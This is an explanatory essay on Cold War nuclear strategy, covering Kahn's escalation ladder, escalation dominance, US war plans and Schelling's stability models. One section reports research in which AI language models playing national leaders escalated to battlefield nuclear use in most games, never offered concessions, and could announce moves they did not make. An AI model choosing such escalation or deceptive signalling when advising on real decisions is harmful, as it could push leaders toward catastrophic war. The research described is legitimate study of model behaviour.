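Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, divided deterrence into three types by what it has to prevent. Type I deters a direct attack on the United States. Type II uses the threat of strategic attack to deter extreme provocations elsewhere, such as an invasion of Western Europe. Type III deters lesser provocations through the fear of a limited response, which need not be military. For example, if the Soviet Union squeezed the West out of Berlin, Kahn expected American defence spending to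 rise to about $100 billion a year and the Soviet Union, as in Korea, to lose more from Western rearmament than it had gained on the ground.

A second-strike capability is enough for Type I deterrence. For Type II, Soviet leaders must believe that the United States would strike first and accept the retaliation. Kahn said that when he asked Americans how many deaths they would accept to honour the commitment to Europe, most answers fell between 10 and 60 million. If retaliation would kill many more than that, the threat is no longer credible. Shelters would reduce the deaths, so Kahn counted them as part of deterrence. He compared a country that could not accept retaliation to one that had signed a non-aggression treaty with the Soviet Union and handed over nearly 200 million hostages.

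But preparing to survive a war can look like preparing to start one, and Kahn warned against appearing "trigger-happy". Well-protected forces reduce this danger but cannot remove it, because a Type II threat works only if Soviet leaders believe the United States might strike first.

Kahn imagined an extreme form of automatic, total retaliation, a Doomsday Machine whose computer would destroy all human life if the Soviet Union crossed a specified line. In *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of his writings, John Wohlstetter (2010) recounts that Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident and controllable. The machine might do well on the first five criteria, but nobody could control it, so a single failure of deterrence would kill everyone.

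Kahn expected people to reject the Doomsday Machine, and he used their reaction to argue against a more respectable policy, relying entirely on mutual annihilation. A government with that policy has something close to what he called a Homicide Pact Machine. It would kill fewer people than the Doomsday Machine, but it would leave leaders just as little to decide if deterrence failed.

### The escalation ladder

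In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn arranged the steps leaders could take between a diplomatic quarrel and all-out war as a ladder of 44 rungs. He divided the rungs into seven groups, with a threshold between each group and the next. He called attacks on the superpowers' own territory "central".

| Group | Rungs | Sample rung | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Solemn and formal declarations (3) | Don't rock the boat |
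| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Show of force (5) | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war (12) | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear war, exemplary (21) | Central sanctuary |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Demonstration attack on the enemy's homeland (26) | Central war |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Constrained disarming attack (36) | City targeting |
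| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Spasm or insensate war (44) | None |

The ladder is a list of options, and Kahn did not think that a crisis had to move through the rungs in order or reach the top. Even the nuclear threshold is not entirely rigid. Kahn placed "Barely nuclear war", rung 15, below it because a weapon might go off by accident or in doubtful circumstances and both sides might agree to overlook it.

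In a hypothetical crisis over Berlin in 1965, East German guards hold up Western convoys with long inspections (rung 7). NATO sends tanks up the motorway, and they meet Soviet tanks coming the other way (rung 9). Someone fires, and within days divisions are fighting (rung 12). NATO is losing, so it explodes one small nuclear weapon over an airfield in East Germany (rung 21) and announces that it will use no more if the Soviet advance stops.

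Soviet leaders could destroy one NATO airfield in reply, which would keep the war on rung 21. They could also use dozens of weapons against NATO's army (rung 23), or cross the next threshold by hitting a target in the United States (rung 26). If they destroyed one airfield and then halted, the two sides might de-escalate by agreeing to a truce where their armies stood, then taking bombers off alert, then negotiating about the road. Kahn thought this would be harder than escalating, because ending a quarrel usually takes both sides and either one can keep it going.

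De-escalation also requires both sides to interpret a strike the same way. NATO means its single explosion as a warning, but the Soviet officers who have lost an airfield may think it is the start of an attack on all their airfields, and they may have only minutes to decide how to respond.

### How escalation dominance is meant to work

A side has escalation dominance if it has the advantage at every higher level of violence. In the Berlin example, NATO is losing on rung 12. But if NATO would win a nuclear battle on rung 23, and the United States would come out ahead in attacks on nuclear forces on rung 36, Soviet leaders gain nothing by climbing. They should make terms on rung 12, or leave the convoys alone in the first place.

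In a book published in 1984, after his death, Kahn set the very high standard that Soviet leaders must always prefer conciliation to further escalation. He acknowledged that meeting it required much larger forces than assured destruction did, but he thought the commitment to defend Western Europe made it necessary.

This reasoning works only if each rung stays separate from the ones above. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that winning is worth 10 to the United States, conceding 0 and all-out war −90. NATO is certain to win on rung 23, but fighting there carries a 15 per cent risk of all-out war. Climbing is then worth

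(0.85 × 10) − (0.15 × 90) = −5,

which is worse than conceding. An advantage on that rung is useful only if the risk is below 10 per cent, and a losing opponent can deliberately raise the risk. If nobody can control escalation, a contest for dominance turns into brinkmanship.

### Where would the fighting stop?

Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, made an early case for limited nuclear war in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957). He thought the threat of all-out war was no longer believable against local aggression, and that American technology would give the West an advantage in a war fought by small, mobile units with nuclear weapons. He suggested that the two sides could agree on limits in advance, such as sparing certain cities and using no weapon above 500 kilotons. By 1961 he had changed his mind and put more weight on conventional forces, partly because neither the American armed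 services nor the NATO allies could agree on what a limited nuclear war would look like, and an enemy was even less likely to share their understanding of it.

Thomas Schelling thought that limits had to be obvious, because governments at war can hardly negotiate them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged it beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Enemies have to find a stopping place in a similar way, and they are more likely to find it at a river or a frontier than at a particular number of kilotons. Everyone understands a ban on nuclear weapons, but a limit that allows some of them raises questions about how many, how large and against what.

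The Korean War supports Schelling. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese and American troops fought each other, but the United States did not bomb China or use nuclear weapons. Kahn also thought the nuclear threshold was the clearest line available in war. He thought uncontrolled escalation was more likely after the second or third use of nuclear weapons than after the first.

Alain Enthoven called the line between conventional and nuclear weapons a "firebreak", and its supporters wanted NATO to build up its conventional forces so that it could avoid crossing that line. Brodie (1965) disputed this view in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*. He argued that people had slipped from abhorring nuclear weapons to assuming that any use of them would start an uncontrollable war. That abhorrence could instead make escalation less likely, because commanders who dread a weapon are less likely to fire it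 automatically.

Brodie thought that using nuclear weapons on the battlefield, or threatening to, was at least as likely to check a war as to expand it. He based this on Soviet caution. During the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, Soviet forces could have jammed the radar that guided Western supply planes down through winter clouds, but they did not. In 1962 they hurried their missiles out of Cuba. He reasoned that since the American advantage increased as a war became more violent, a small nuclear strike would show Soviet leaders the danger of fighting on and give them good reason to stop.

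Part of this argument soon weakened, because the American advantage shrank as Soviet forces grew in the late 1960s. The evidence of Soviet caution also comes from crises in which nobody had attacked Soviet troops, so it is a poor guide to how Soviet leaders would have behaved after a nuclear strike on their army. An opponent as careful as Brodie described might also have stopped without such a strike. His point that a firebreak needs the enemy's cooperation was stronger, but every other limit, including his own, needs it too.

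### Exercises, war games and broken telephones

In NATO's Carte Blanche exercise of June 1955, aircraft simulated dropping 335 atomic bombs over a few days, most of them on West Germany. Press reports put the simulated German casualties at up to 1.7 million dead and 3.5 million wounded, without counting fallout. The exercise showed that a nuclear war could stay limited for Americans while destroying the country they were defending, though it did not test whether such a war would spread to the superpowers' homelands. Brodie reports that the French prime minister, Georges Pompidou, later complained of this disparity. Brodie replied that geography had put the enemy on Europe's borders, and that Europeans had not refused American help on those grounds in 1917 or 1941.

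Proud Prophet, a secret Pentagon war game held in June 1983, tested whether a nuclear war would spread. Schelling helped design it, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger took part. Paul Bracken, who was also there, described it in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). The American team tried limited nuclear strikes to persuade the Soviet team to stop. The Soviet team treated them as an attack on their country and answered with a huge salvo. The game ended with half a billion people dead in the first exchanges and at least as many more expected to die from radiation and starvation. Americans played the Soviet team, so the game is evidence of what American experts expected Soviet leaders to do. Much of the official record is also still secret. Even so, the American team's failure to make limited strikes work is a problem for those who support them.

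Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, gave a more physical reason for doubt in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981). Leaders can limit a war only if they know what has happened, can give orders to their forces and can talk to the enemy. These abilities depended on a small number of command posts, radars, satellites and radio links, which were much easier to destroy than missile silos. Explosions could also disable some of them unintentionally. In 1962 the electromagnetic pulse from an American nuclear test 250 miles above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. Ball concluded that control would become very difficult after several tens of strategic weapons had been used, even if both sides avoided attacking command systems.

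They might not avoid it, since headquarters are tempting targets. But destroying them may also kill the only people who could order a ceasefire.

The United States has improved its command systems since 1981, but Ball's argument still helps show where on Kahn's ladder the disagreement lies. After one or two explosions, both governments would probably still have working communications and an enormous incentive to stop. Kahn had good reason to want leaders to prepare for that moment. His higher rungs are much less plausible. Rung 34 is a "slow-motion counterforce war", in which the two sides destroy each other's missiles a few at a time. Leaders would have to keep bargaining long after Ball expected them to lose control.

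### Language models on the ladder

Researchers have put AI language models in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), found that all five models it tested escalated, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used a ladder of 30 options adapted from Kahn's. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

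At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Payne reports that both sides also made nuclear threats in 95 per cent of games, and King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for threats. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a rule simulating accidents moved its chosen action further up the escalation ladder. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the ladder's eight kinds of concession, which ranged from a token gesture to surrender.

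Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, mostly because it held back while its opponent escalated. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, often through sudden nuclear escalation near the end. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

Payne sees support for Kahn in the success of the models that escalated more readily. But escalation dominance worked in these games largely because the scoring rewarded it. The side that chose the higher rung of the escalation ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side won outright once it was far enough ahead. All-out war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. The rules also penalized concessions, which may partly explain why none of the models offered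 any.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much more restraint with a different set-up. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, they gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The models answered every version of each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

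Payne's games gave the models more chances to use a nuclear weapon, but that does not explain the whole difference. The two sides together made about 31 decisions in an average game. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, just under half the games would include it, far fewer than 95 per cent. The models also differed, but the incentives probably matter more. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation and did not make winning a goal.

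The language in which an AI model reasons can affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told models to win a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and did not need to strike, it launched in 93 per cent of runs if told to reason in English, but in 37 per cent if the same English prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models tested launched in most runs whatever the language.

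None of this is direct evidence about human leaders. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a study of how models respond to classic problems in international relations, does not claim that they mirror people or states. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Brodie noted in 1965 that even human players cannot reproduce the fear and responsibility of a real crisis. A model has no city to lose. It has also probably learned from the books of Kahn and Schelling, so its references to escalation dominance are not independent support for their theories.

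The simulations are more useful for judging how a model might behave as an adviser. League and Dawson ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that nobody yet knows what causes models to escalate. Models' advice may also be inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. On 24 per cent of the questions, the model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others.

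## What did American nuclear policy actually adopt?

The American war plans of the 1950s and early 1960s had almost none of the intermediate steps on Kahn's ladder, partly because of money. When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the United States was fighting an expensive war in Korea, and he feared that spending on that scale would eventually damage the economy. Nuclear weapons cost less than maintaining enough troops to match the Soviet and Chinese armies.

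### Massive retaliation

On 29 October 1953 the National Security Council (1953) adopted NSC 162/2, a secret policy statement. According to the State Department's record of the discussion, Eisenhower's adviser Robert Cutler briefed members on points that included the draft's emphasis on "massive retaliatory offensive capability" and the "normalization of atomic weapons". Under the final text, the armed forces could consider nuclear weapons to be as available as other munitions if fighting broke out.

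Secretary of State John Foster Dulles made the policy public in January 1954, when he said that the United States would rely mainly on a great capacity to retaliate "instantly, by means and at places of our choosing". Newspapers called this massive retaliation. In April Dulles explained in Foreign Affairs that he had not meant turning every local war into a world war, but he did not specify which ones he meant.

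William Kaufmann, then at Princeton, replied in a paper called *The Requirements of Deterrence* that Soviet leaders would judge the threat by what the United States had done before, and by what its voters and allies would put up with. The United States had fought for three years in Korea without using the bomb. In the spring of 1954 it let France lose the battle of Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. The Soviet Union was also acquiring hydrogen bombs, so carrying out the threat might soon do as much damage to the United States as to the enemy. If Soviet leaders defied the threat over a small country, an American president would have to start a nuclear war or back down. Kaufmann wanted forces that could fight local wars, so that the response would be in proportion to the attack.

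### The first integrated war plan

By 1960 the Strategic Air Command, the Navy and the regional commanders were each planning their own nuclear attacks, sometimes on the same targets. Eisenhower's government had them combine these into one plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. The first version, for fiscal year 1962, took effect in April 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1961) described it to President Kennedy that September in a briefing called *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)*.

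Planners had started with more than 80,000 potential targets and cut them to 3,729 installations, which they grouped around 1,060 aim points. About 800 of the aim points were military. The plan's 14 options differed mainly in how many weapons the United States would launch, which depended on how long it had to prepare. They ranged from the alert force alone to everything the country could get ready in 14 hours or more.

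An earlier Joint Chiefs paper, from June 1961, estimated how many people U.S. war plans would kill. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) describes the paper.

| | Alert force | Full force |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and missiles | 1,004 | 2,244 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1,685 | 3,267 |
| Cities attacked | 199 | 295 |
| Soviet dead | about 80 million | 108 million |

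The full attack would have killed half the Soviet population, along with 104 million people in China and 2.6 million in Poland. Another Joint Chiefs estimate, which Daniel Ellsberg later disclosed, was 275 million dead, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that gets government records declassified.

These numbers were high partly because planners insisted on near-certainty. Suppose each weapon has a 60 per cent chance of reaching its target. Two weapons give an 84 per cent chance that at least one arrives, three give 94 per cent and four give 97 per cent. Eisenhower had approved a minimum of 75 per cent, which takes two weapons. For targets that directly threatened the United States, planners wanted 95 per cent, which takes four, and usually more than one of the four would get through. Planners would have assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a Soviet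 city the size of Nagasaki, which a single bomb of about 20 kilotons had devastated.

The National Security Archive, which published that comparison, also reports that senior commanders called the plan a "hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy" and that Eisenhower later said it frightened the devil out of him.

Kennedy could in principle have ordered the forces to spare cities, but the Joint Chiefs advised against it. They had designed the plan "for execution as a whole", and bombers held back might be destroyed before they could be used. They also doubted that Soviet leaders could tell an attack on military targets from an attack on everything, because many bases were near cities and fallout would kill millions either way. Even a pre-emptive attack would severely damage only an estimated 42 per cent of Soviet long-range nuclear forces.

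### Flexible response and the Ann Arbor speech

Robert McNamara wanted more choices. Under the approach it called flexible response, the Kennedy administration sought to build up conventional armies so that NATO would not need to use nuclear weapons early, and to give the president nuclear options other than one enormous attack.

McNamara presented the nuclear half publicly in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962. In the extracts Air & Space Forces Magazine reprints as *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (1962), he said the main aim in a nuclear war should be "destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population". The United States would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet society, which would give Soviet leaders a strong incentive to spare American cities.

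The next war plan, SIOP-63, took effect that August. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) describes its five main attack options, which separated nuclear forces, other military forces and cities. But planners still wanted a 90 per cent expectancy of severe damage to nuclear sites, and they assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. They also doubted McNamara's reasoning, because nobody could know whether Soviet leaders would spare cities in return, and the communications needed for a controlled war would probably not survive.

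Francis Gavin's *The Myth of Flexible Response* (2001) goes further, arguing that the policy was largely rhetoric, at least in Europe. In private, Kennedy and McNamara doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war. They also considered withdrawing troops from Europe because keeping them there drained American dollars and gold, even though a serious conventional defence would have needed more. Gavin thinks much of the policy's purpose was political, especially keeping West Germany from wanting its own nuclear weapons.

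McNamara's words are compatible with this. The website History in Pieces, introducing McNamara (1963), *NATO Ministerial Meeting Remarks by Secretary McNamara*, says that he chided European members for spending too little on defence and linked this to the American payments deficit. But he would also have said this if he wanted a stronger conventional defence, and the administration did raise the number of combat-ready American army divisions from 11 to 16. The conventional half of the policy was real, though it fell well short of its aims. Gavin's case is strongest on nuclear weapons. According to Burr, SIOP-63 did not give Kennedy and McNamara the flexibility they thought they needed, and truly limited options became available only in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

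### Assured destruction as a budget rule

McNamara soon stopped emphasising sparing cities. Many Americans feared that talk of limited nuclear war made war more likely. European governments disliked his criticism of small national nuclear forces, and Soviet leaders could read a plan to destroy their weapons as a plan to strike first. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* recounts that secret studies had also persuaded Kennedy that there was a "nuclear stalemate" even if the United States launched first.

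The doctrine was also expensive. Leitenberg (2026) explains in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* that the forces needed for counterforce depend on the other side's forces and on who has already fired. If the Soviet Union built another 100 silos, the Air Force could ask for another 200 warheads to attack them. General Power of the Strategic Air Command wanted as many as 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

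For McNamara, cities were a fixed set of targets. His analysts asked how much damage the American weapons that survived a Soviet first strike could do, and he decided that destroying 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry would be enough. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked on the calculations, as calling this standard a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense". Their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) gives the following estimates for the Soviet Union in 1972.

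| Delivered megaton-equivalents | Soviet dead | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |

A megaton-equivalent measures the area a weapon can destroy, which grows with the two-thirds power of its explosive force. A 100-kiloton warhead therefore counts as about 0.2 megaton-equivalents, although it has only a tenth of the explosive force of a one-megaton weapon.

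Increasing the force from 100 to 200 weapons adds 15 million dead and raises the share of industry destroyed by 13 percentage points. Increasing it from 400 to 800 requires four times as many additional weapons and adds 22 million dead, but raises industrial destruction by only one point. McNamara could therefore tell the armed services that 400 already exceeded his standard and that doubling it would add little. The case for stopping there is weaker on the population figures alone, since the share of the population killed rises by nine points with each of the last two doublings.

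The 400 one-megaton weapons had to reach their targets, so the United States needed to own more than 400. If half the force survives a first strike, 80 per cent of the survivors work and 80 per cent of those get past the defences, 32 per cent of the original force arrives. The United States would therefore need 1,250 weapons to deliver 400.

In practice the rule limited the arsenal's growth but did not force cuts. In his 1967 speech on mutual deterrence, McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* kept the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles but proposed giving some of them several warheads each.

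Critics have attacked the calculation from opposite directions. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) argue in *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals* that the calculation greatly understated deaths, partly because it seems to have left out fallout and economic collapse. They quote McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, who thought even ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". The defence analyst Keith Payne (2012) objects that the method only appears to answer "how much is enough?" with mathematical precision.

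Both criticisms have merit, because the curve measures the damage weapons would do to the Soviet Union and contains no evidence about what Soviet leaders feared. McNamara himself had used a higher standard in 1965, which called for destroying a quarter to a third of the population and two-thirds of industry. The rule was much better at showing when more weapons would add little damage than at showing how much damage would deter the Soviet Union.

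### Where "MAD" came from

McNamara's phrase was "assured destruction". Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, popularised "mutual assured destruction" because he liked the acronym, MAD. He wrote in 1971 that as a goal it was "almost literally, mad". Brennan supported missile defence and objected to people who wanted to leave Americans exposed so that Soviet leaders would feel secure.

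Brennan's insult became the standard name for a vulnerability that existed whatever American presidents chose. Once the Soviet Union had enough protected missiles, it could destroy the United States even if American plans targeted only airfields and silos. Brennan's objection applies to the decision governments did make, to limit defences that might have reduced their vulnerability, but not to recognising that the vulnerability existed.

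Assured destruction helped McNamara decide how many weapons to buy, but planners in Omaha decided where to aim them. SIOP-62 shows why the standard for buying weapons is a misleading guide to their targets, and vice versa. About four-fifths of the plan's aim points were on military targets, yet it would have killed half the Soviet population, about twice the share that McNamara later set as his standard for destroying a society.

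### The war plans after assured destruction

SIOP-63 shaped American planning until the mid-1970s, so the military continued to aim at Soviet forces while officials talked about assured destruction. In January 1974 Richard Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, ordering planners to prepare limited strikes that might stop a war early. If those strikes failed, American forces were to destroy what the Soviet Union would need to recover as a major power, but planners were not to target population as such.

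Defense Secretary James Schlesinger defended the change to sceptical senators. According to Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War*, he presented calculations in which a Soviet attack on all 1,054 American missile silos killed about 800,000 civilians. The calculations assumed that each silo was hit by one warhead and that people used extensive civil defences. The Office of Technology Assessment later estimated that such an attack would kill between 2 million and 20 million people.

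Jimmy Carter went further in Presidential Directive 59, which he signed in July 1980. Planners were to threaten what they thought Soviet leaders valued most, including their military forces and means of political control, and to prepare for a war that might last longer than a few hours. This "countervailing strategy" was meant to convince Soviet leaders that they could not win at any level of nuclear war, which is a lower standard than Kahn's for escalation dominance.

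The United States also built a much larger arsenal than assured destruction required. Feiveson and colleagues proposed a force of 2,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each and calculated that about half would survive a first strike. The surviving 1,000 warheads would total roughly 200 megaton-equivalents, enough to meet McNamara's standard if nearly all of them reached their targets. In 1985 the United States had about 20,800 warheads. Feiveson and colleagues attribute the refusal to accept a smaller force mainly to the demand for weapons that could strike military targets.

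The Defense Department's 2024 employment strategy openly commits to counterforce, which puts it closer to the war plans than to assured destruction. Guidance from 2013 requires planners to distinguish between military and civilian targets and to try to minimise civilian harm. The Joint Chiefs' warning to Kennedy about fallout and nearby cities still applies to any large attack.

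## When do nuclear forces make war less likely?

Weapons that can destroy an enemy's missiles may discourage that enemy from attacking, but they also give it a reason to fire the missiles before it loses them. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear of being attacked first could start a war that neither side wanted. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

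### Why rational fear does not spiral

In Schelling's game, each side either attacks or holds back. The table shows what each choice brings to the side that makes it.

| | The other side holds back | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | −0.5 |
| Attack | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides, so two calm and reliable governments would not attack. Schelling then supposed that each might attack through madness or a mistake, even after choosing not to, and that both knew how likely this was.

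Suppose the chance is 0.2 for each side. If both choose to hold back, the probability of peace is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Each side is as likely to surprise the other as to be surprised, so those cases cancel out and holding back is worth 0.64. Attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so both sides hold back. If the chance is 0.8, holding back is worth 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so both attack.

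To find where the choice changes, let *h* be the value of a successful surprise attack, so that suffering one is worth −*h*. Let *P* be the chance that the other side attacks irrationally. A government's own irrational attack would happen whatever it chose, so it can leave that case out. Holding back is better when

(1 − *P*) − *Ph* > (1 − *P*)*h*,

which simplifies to

*P* < 1 − *h*.

With *h* at 0.5, the threshold is 50 per cent. At 49 per cent, both sides choose peace and war can come only from the irrational attacks, while at 51 per cent both attack for certain. This change is sudden, whereas Schelling had expected each side's fear to increase the other's gradually. If the chance of an irrational attack is 20 per cent, each government can see that this is too low to make the other attack in self-defence, so neither has anything to fear beyond the original 20 per cent.

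One unreliable government is enough to cause a war. If it has a 60 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, its rival will strike in self-defence. The unreliable government can foresee this, so it will attack too, and both end up with a payoff of 0. Schelling noticed that both would do better if the rival could not attack by surprise, because it would then gain nothing by attacking and would hold back. He compared the two governments to business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. A country might similarly gain by paying for its enemy's warning system.

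### How a warning system can produce a spiral

Schelling got the spiral he was looking for by having each government choose how sensitive to make its warning system, instead of whether to attack. The system can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and on a fixed budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will accept more false alarms. In the model, a false alarm can make it attack by mistake, so its rival is in more danger and makes its own system more sensitive.

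Suppose that for every percentage point of extra danger from its rival, each government raises its own chance of a mistaken attack by half a point. An accident that adds 4 points to one side's chance adds 2 to the other's, which adds 1 to the first side's, and so on. The additions shrink, and the increases settle at about 5.3 and 2.7 points. If *a* and *b* are the two governments' responses to each point of danger, the first side's total increase is the original shock multiplied by

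1 / (1 − *ab*).

The system is stable if *ab* is less than 1. If each government responds with 1.2 points instead of half a point, every addition is larger than the last and the fear keeps growing.

Both governments could reduce the danger by agreeing to make their warning systems less sensitive. Schelling found that if they were equally likely to attack irrationally and had to have identical systems, they would do best with none. But neither could easily check that the other was keeping an agreement to reduce sensitivity, because the danger depends on how long commanders would wait for confirmation.

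Economists who followed John Maynard Keynes called the expression above the "multiplier" and used it to calculate how far national income would move after a shock. Wilson showed that Schelling brought this mathematics with him from economics. Schelling himself never saw a connection between his economics and his work on deterrence. Wilson also found no sign that Schelling yet knew RAND's work on protecting nuclear forces. That September, Wohlstetter pencilled the words "stable equilibrium" into a draft of *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. By December, Schelling was calling the balance stable when neither side could strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) reports that historians still disagree about whether Schelling, Brodie or Wohlstetter had the idea first.

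Keynesians had a reason to discard models without a stable equilibrium, since real economies stay at roughly the same level for long periods. Nobody had comparable evidence about nuclear powers in a crisis. An idea from economics could still be right about nuclear weapons, but although Schelling worked out what stability would require, he had no way to measure *a* and *b* for the United States and the Soviet Union.

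### Why too few missiles can be dangerous

Strategists came to use "stability" in two senses. Crisis stability means that neither side has an incentive to strike first when war seems near. Arms-race stability means that neither side has an incentive to build more forces in response to the other's.

New weapons can damage crisis stability even if they strengthen deterrence in quiet times. Ellsberg gave the example of placing unprotected American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. Suppose Soviet leaders value peace at 0, striking first at −60 and suffering a first strike at −80. They will wait unless they think the chance of an American attack is above 75 per cent (60/80). A Soviet first strike would destroy most of the new missiles, so the missiles lower the value of striking first only slightly, to −61. But they could do great damage if the United States fired them first, which might lower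 the value of suffering a first strike to −120. The threshold then falls to about 51 per cent (61/120), which makes Soviet leaders much more likely to attack in a crisis, though slightly less likely to do so in a quiet year.

By this reasoning, the most reassuring weapon is one that can destroy cities but cannot hit missiles. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) accepted this conclusion and compared the resulting stand-off to an exchange of hostages. He also thought that the US Navy had to look for a way to detect submarines, in case the Soviet Union found one first, but that Americans should perhaps hope there was none to find. Soviet leaders would have less reason to fire early if they trusted their submarines to survive.

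Schelling also questioned the assumption that fewer missiles are safer. He supposed that a country needs about 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target.

| Missiles the defender has | Missiles needed to reduce them to 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1 to 1 |
| 400 | 800 | 2 to 1 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 3 to 1 |

If a treaty allowed each side 200 missiles, either side could fire all of its missiles and leave the other with the bare minimum of 100. A few hidden extras would take the other side below that. If the treaty allowed 800, a side that cheated would need to build another 1,600 in secret to do the same. Schelling concluded that partial disarmament might make the balance less stable, and that an arms race does not always do so.

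Here crisis stability and arms-race stability conflict, since the two sides have to build more missiles to make a first strike less attractive. They also conflict over inspection, which can reassure each government that its rival is not building in secret but may also reveal where the missiles are. Schelling recalled a time when hurricane winds immobilised a very large share of America's B-36 bombers. It was much better for the Soviet Union to know that this could happen than to know exactly when it was happening.

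### Several warheads on one missile

In Schelling's table, each missile has one warhead. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles whose warheads could each hit a different target, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. If every missile carries three warheads, 800 missiles can carry the 2,400 warheads needed to attack the other side's 800 missiles. The attacker then needs no more missiles than the defender, so large numbers no longer provide the safety that Schelling found in them.

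Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and one warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, a country that fires everything destroys 80 enemy missiles and has none left, while its victim has 20. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker needs only 20 missiles to aim two warheads at every silo. About four enemy missiles survive, carrying 40 warheads, and the attacker still has 80 missiles with 800 warheads.

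The threat of 40 surviving warheads would probably prevent an attack in a quiet year, but it is much less reliable in a crisis, when each government knows that the other could fire first. Multiple warheads are less dangerous in this respect when they are on submarines that the enemy cannot find.

Arms control made the problem worse at first. A 1972 American–Soviet agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads, so both countries put more warheads on the launchers they had. In the example, each country could restore crisis stability by replacing its 100 missiles with 1,000 single-warhead ones, because an attacker would then use up at least one warhead for each one it destroyed. But this would break any tight limit on launchers, and the rival might mistake the 900 new silos for a build-up. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, a treaty banning multiple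 warheads on land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

### Missile defence

Defending missiles has a very different effect from defending cities. Schelling found an even chance of saving Chicago from a large hydrogen bomb discouraging, but a defence of missile silos can fail half the time and still save enough missiles to retaliate. It also leaves the defender's cities exposed, so the enemy has no new reason to fear a first strike.

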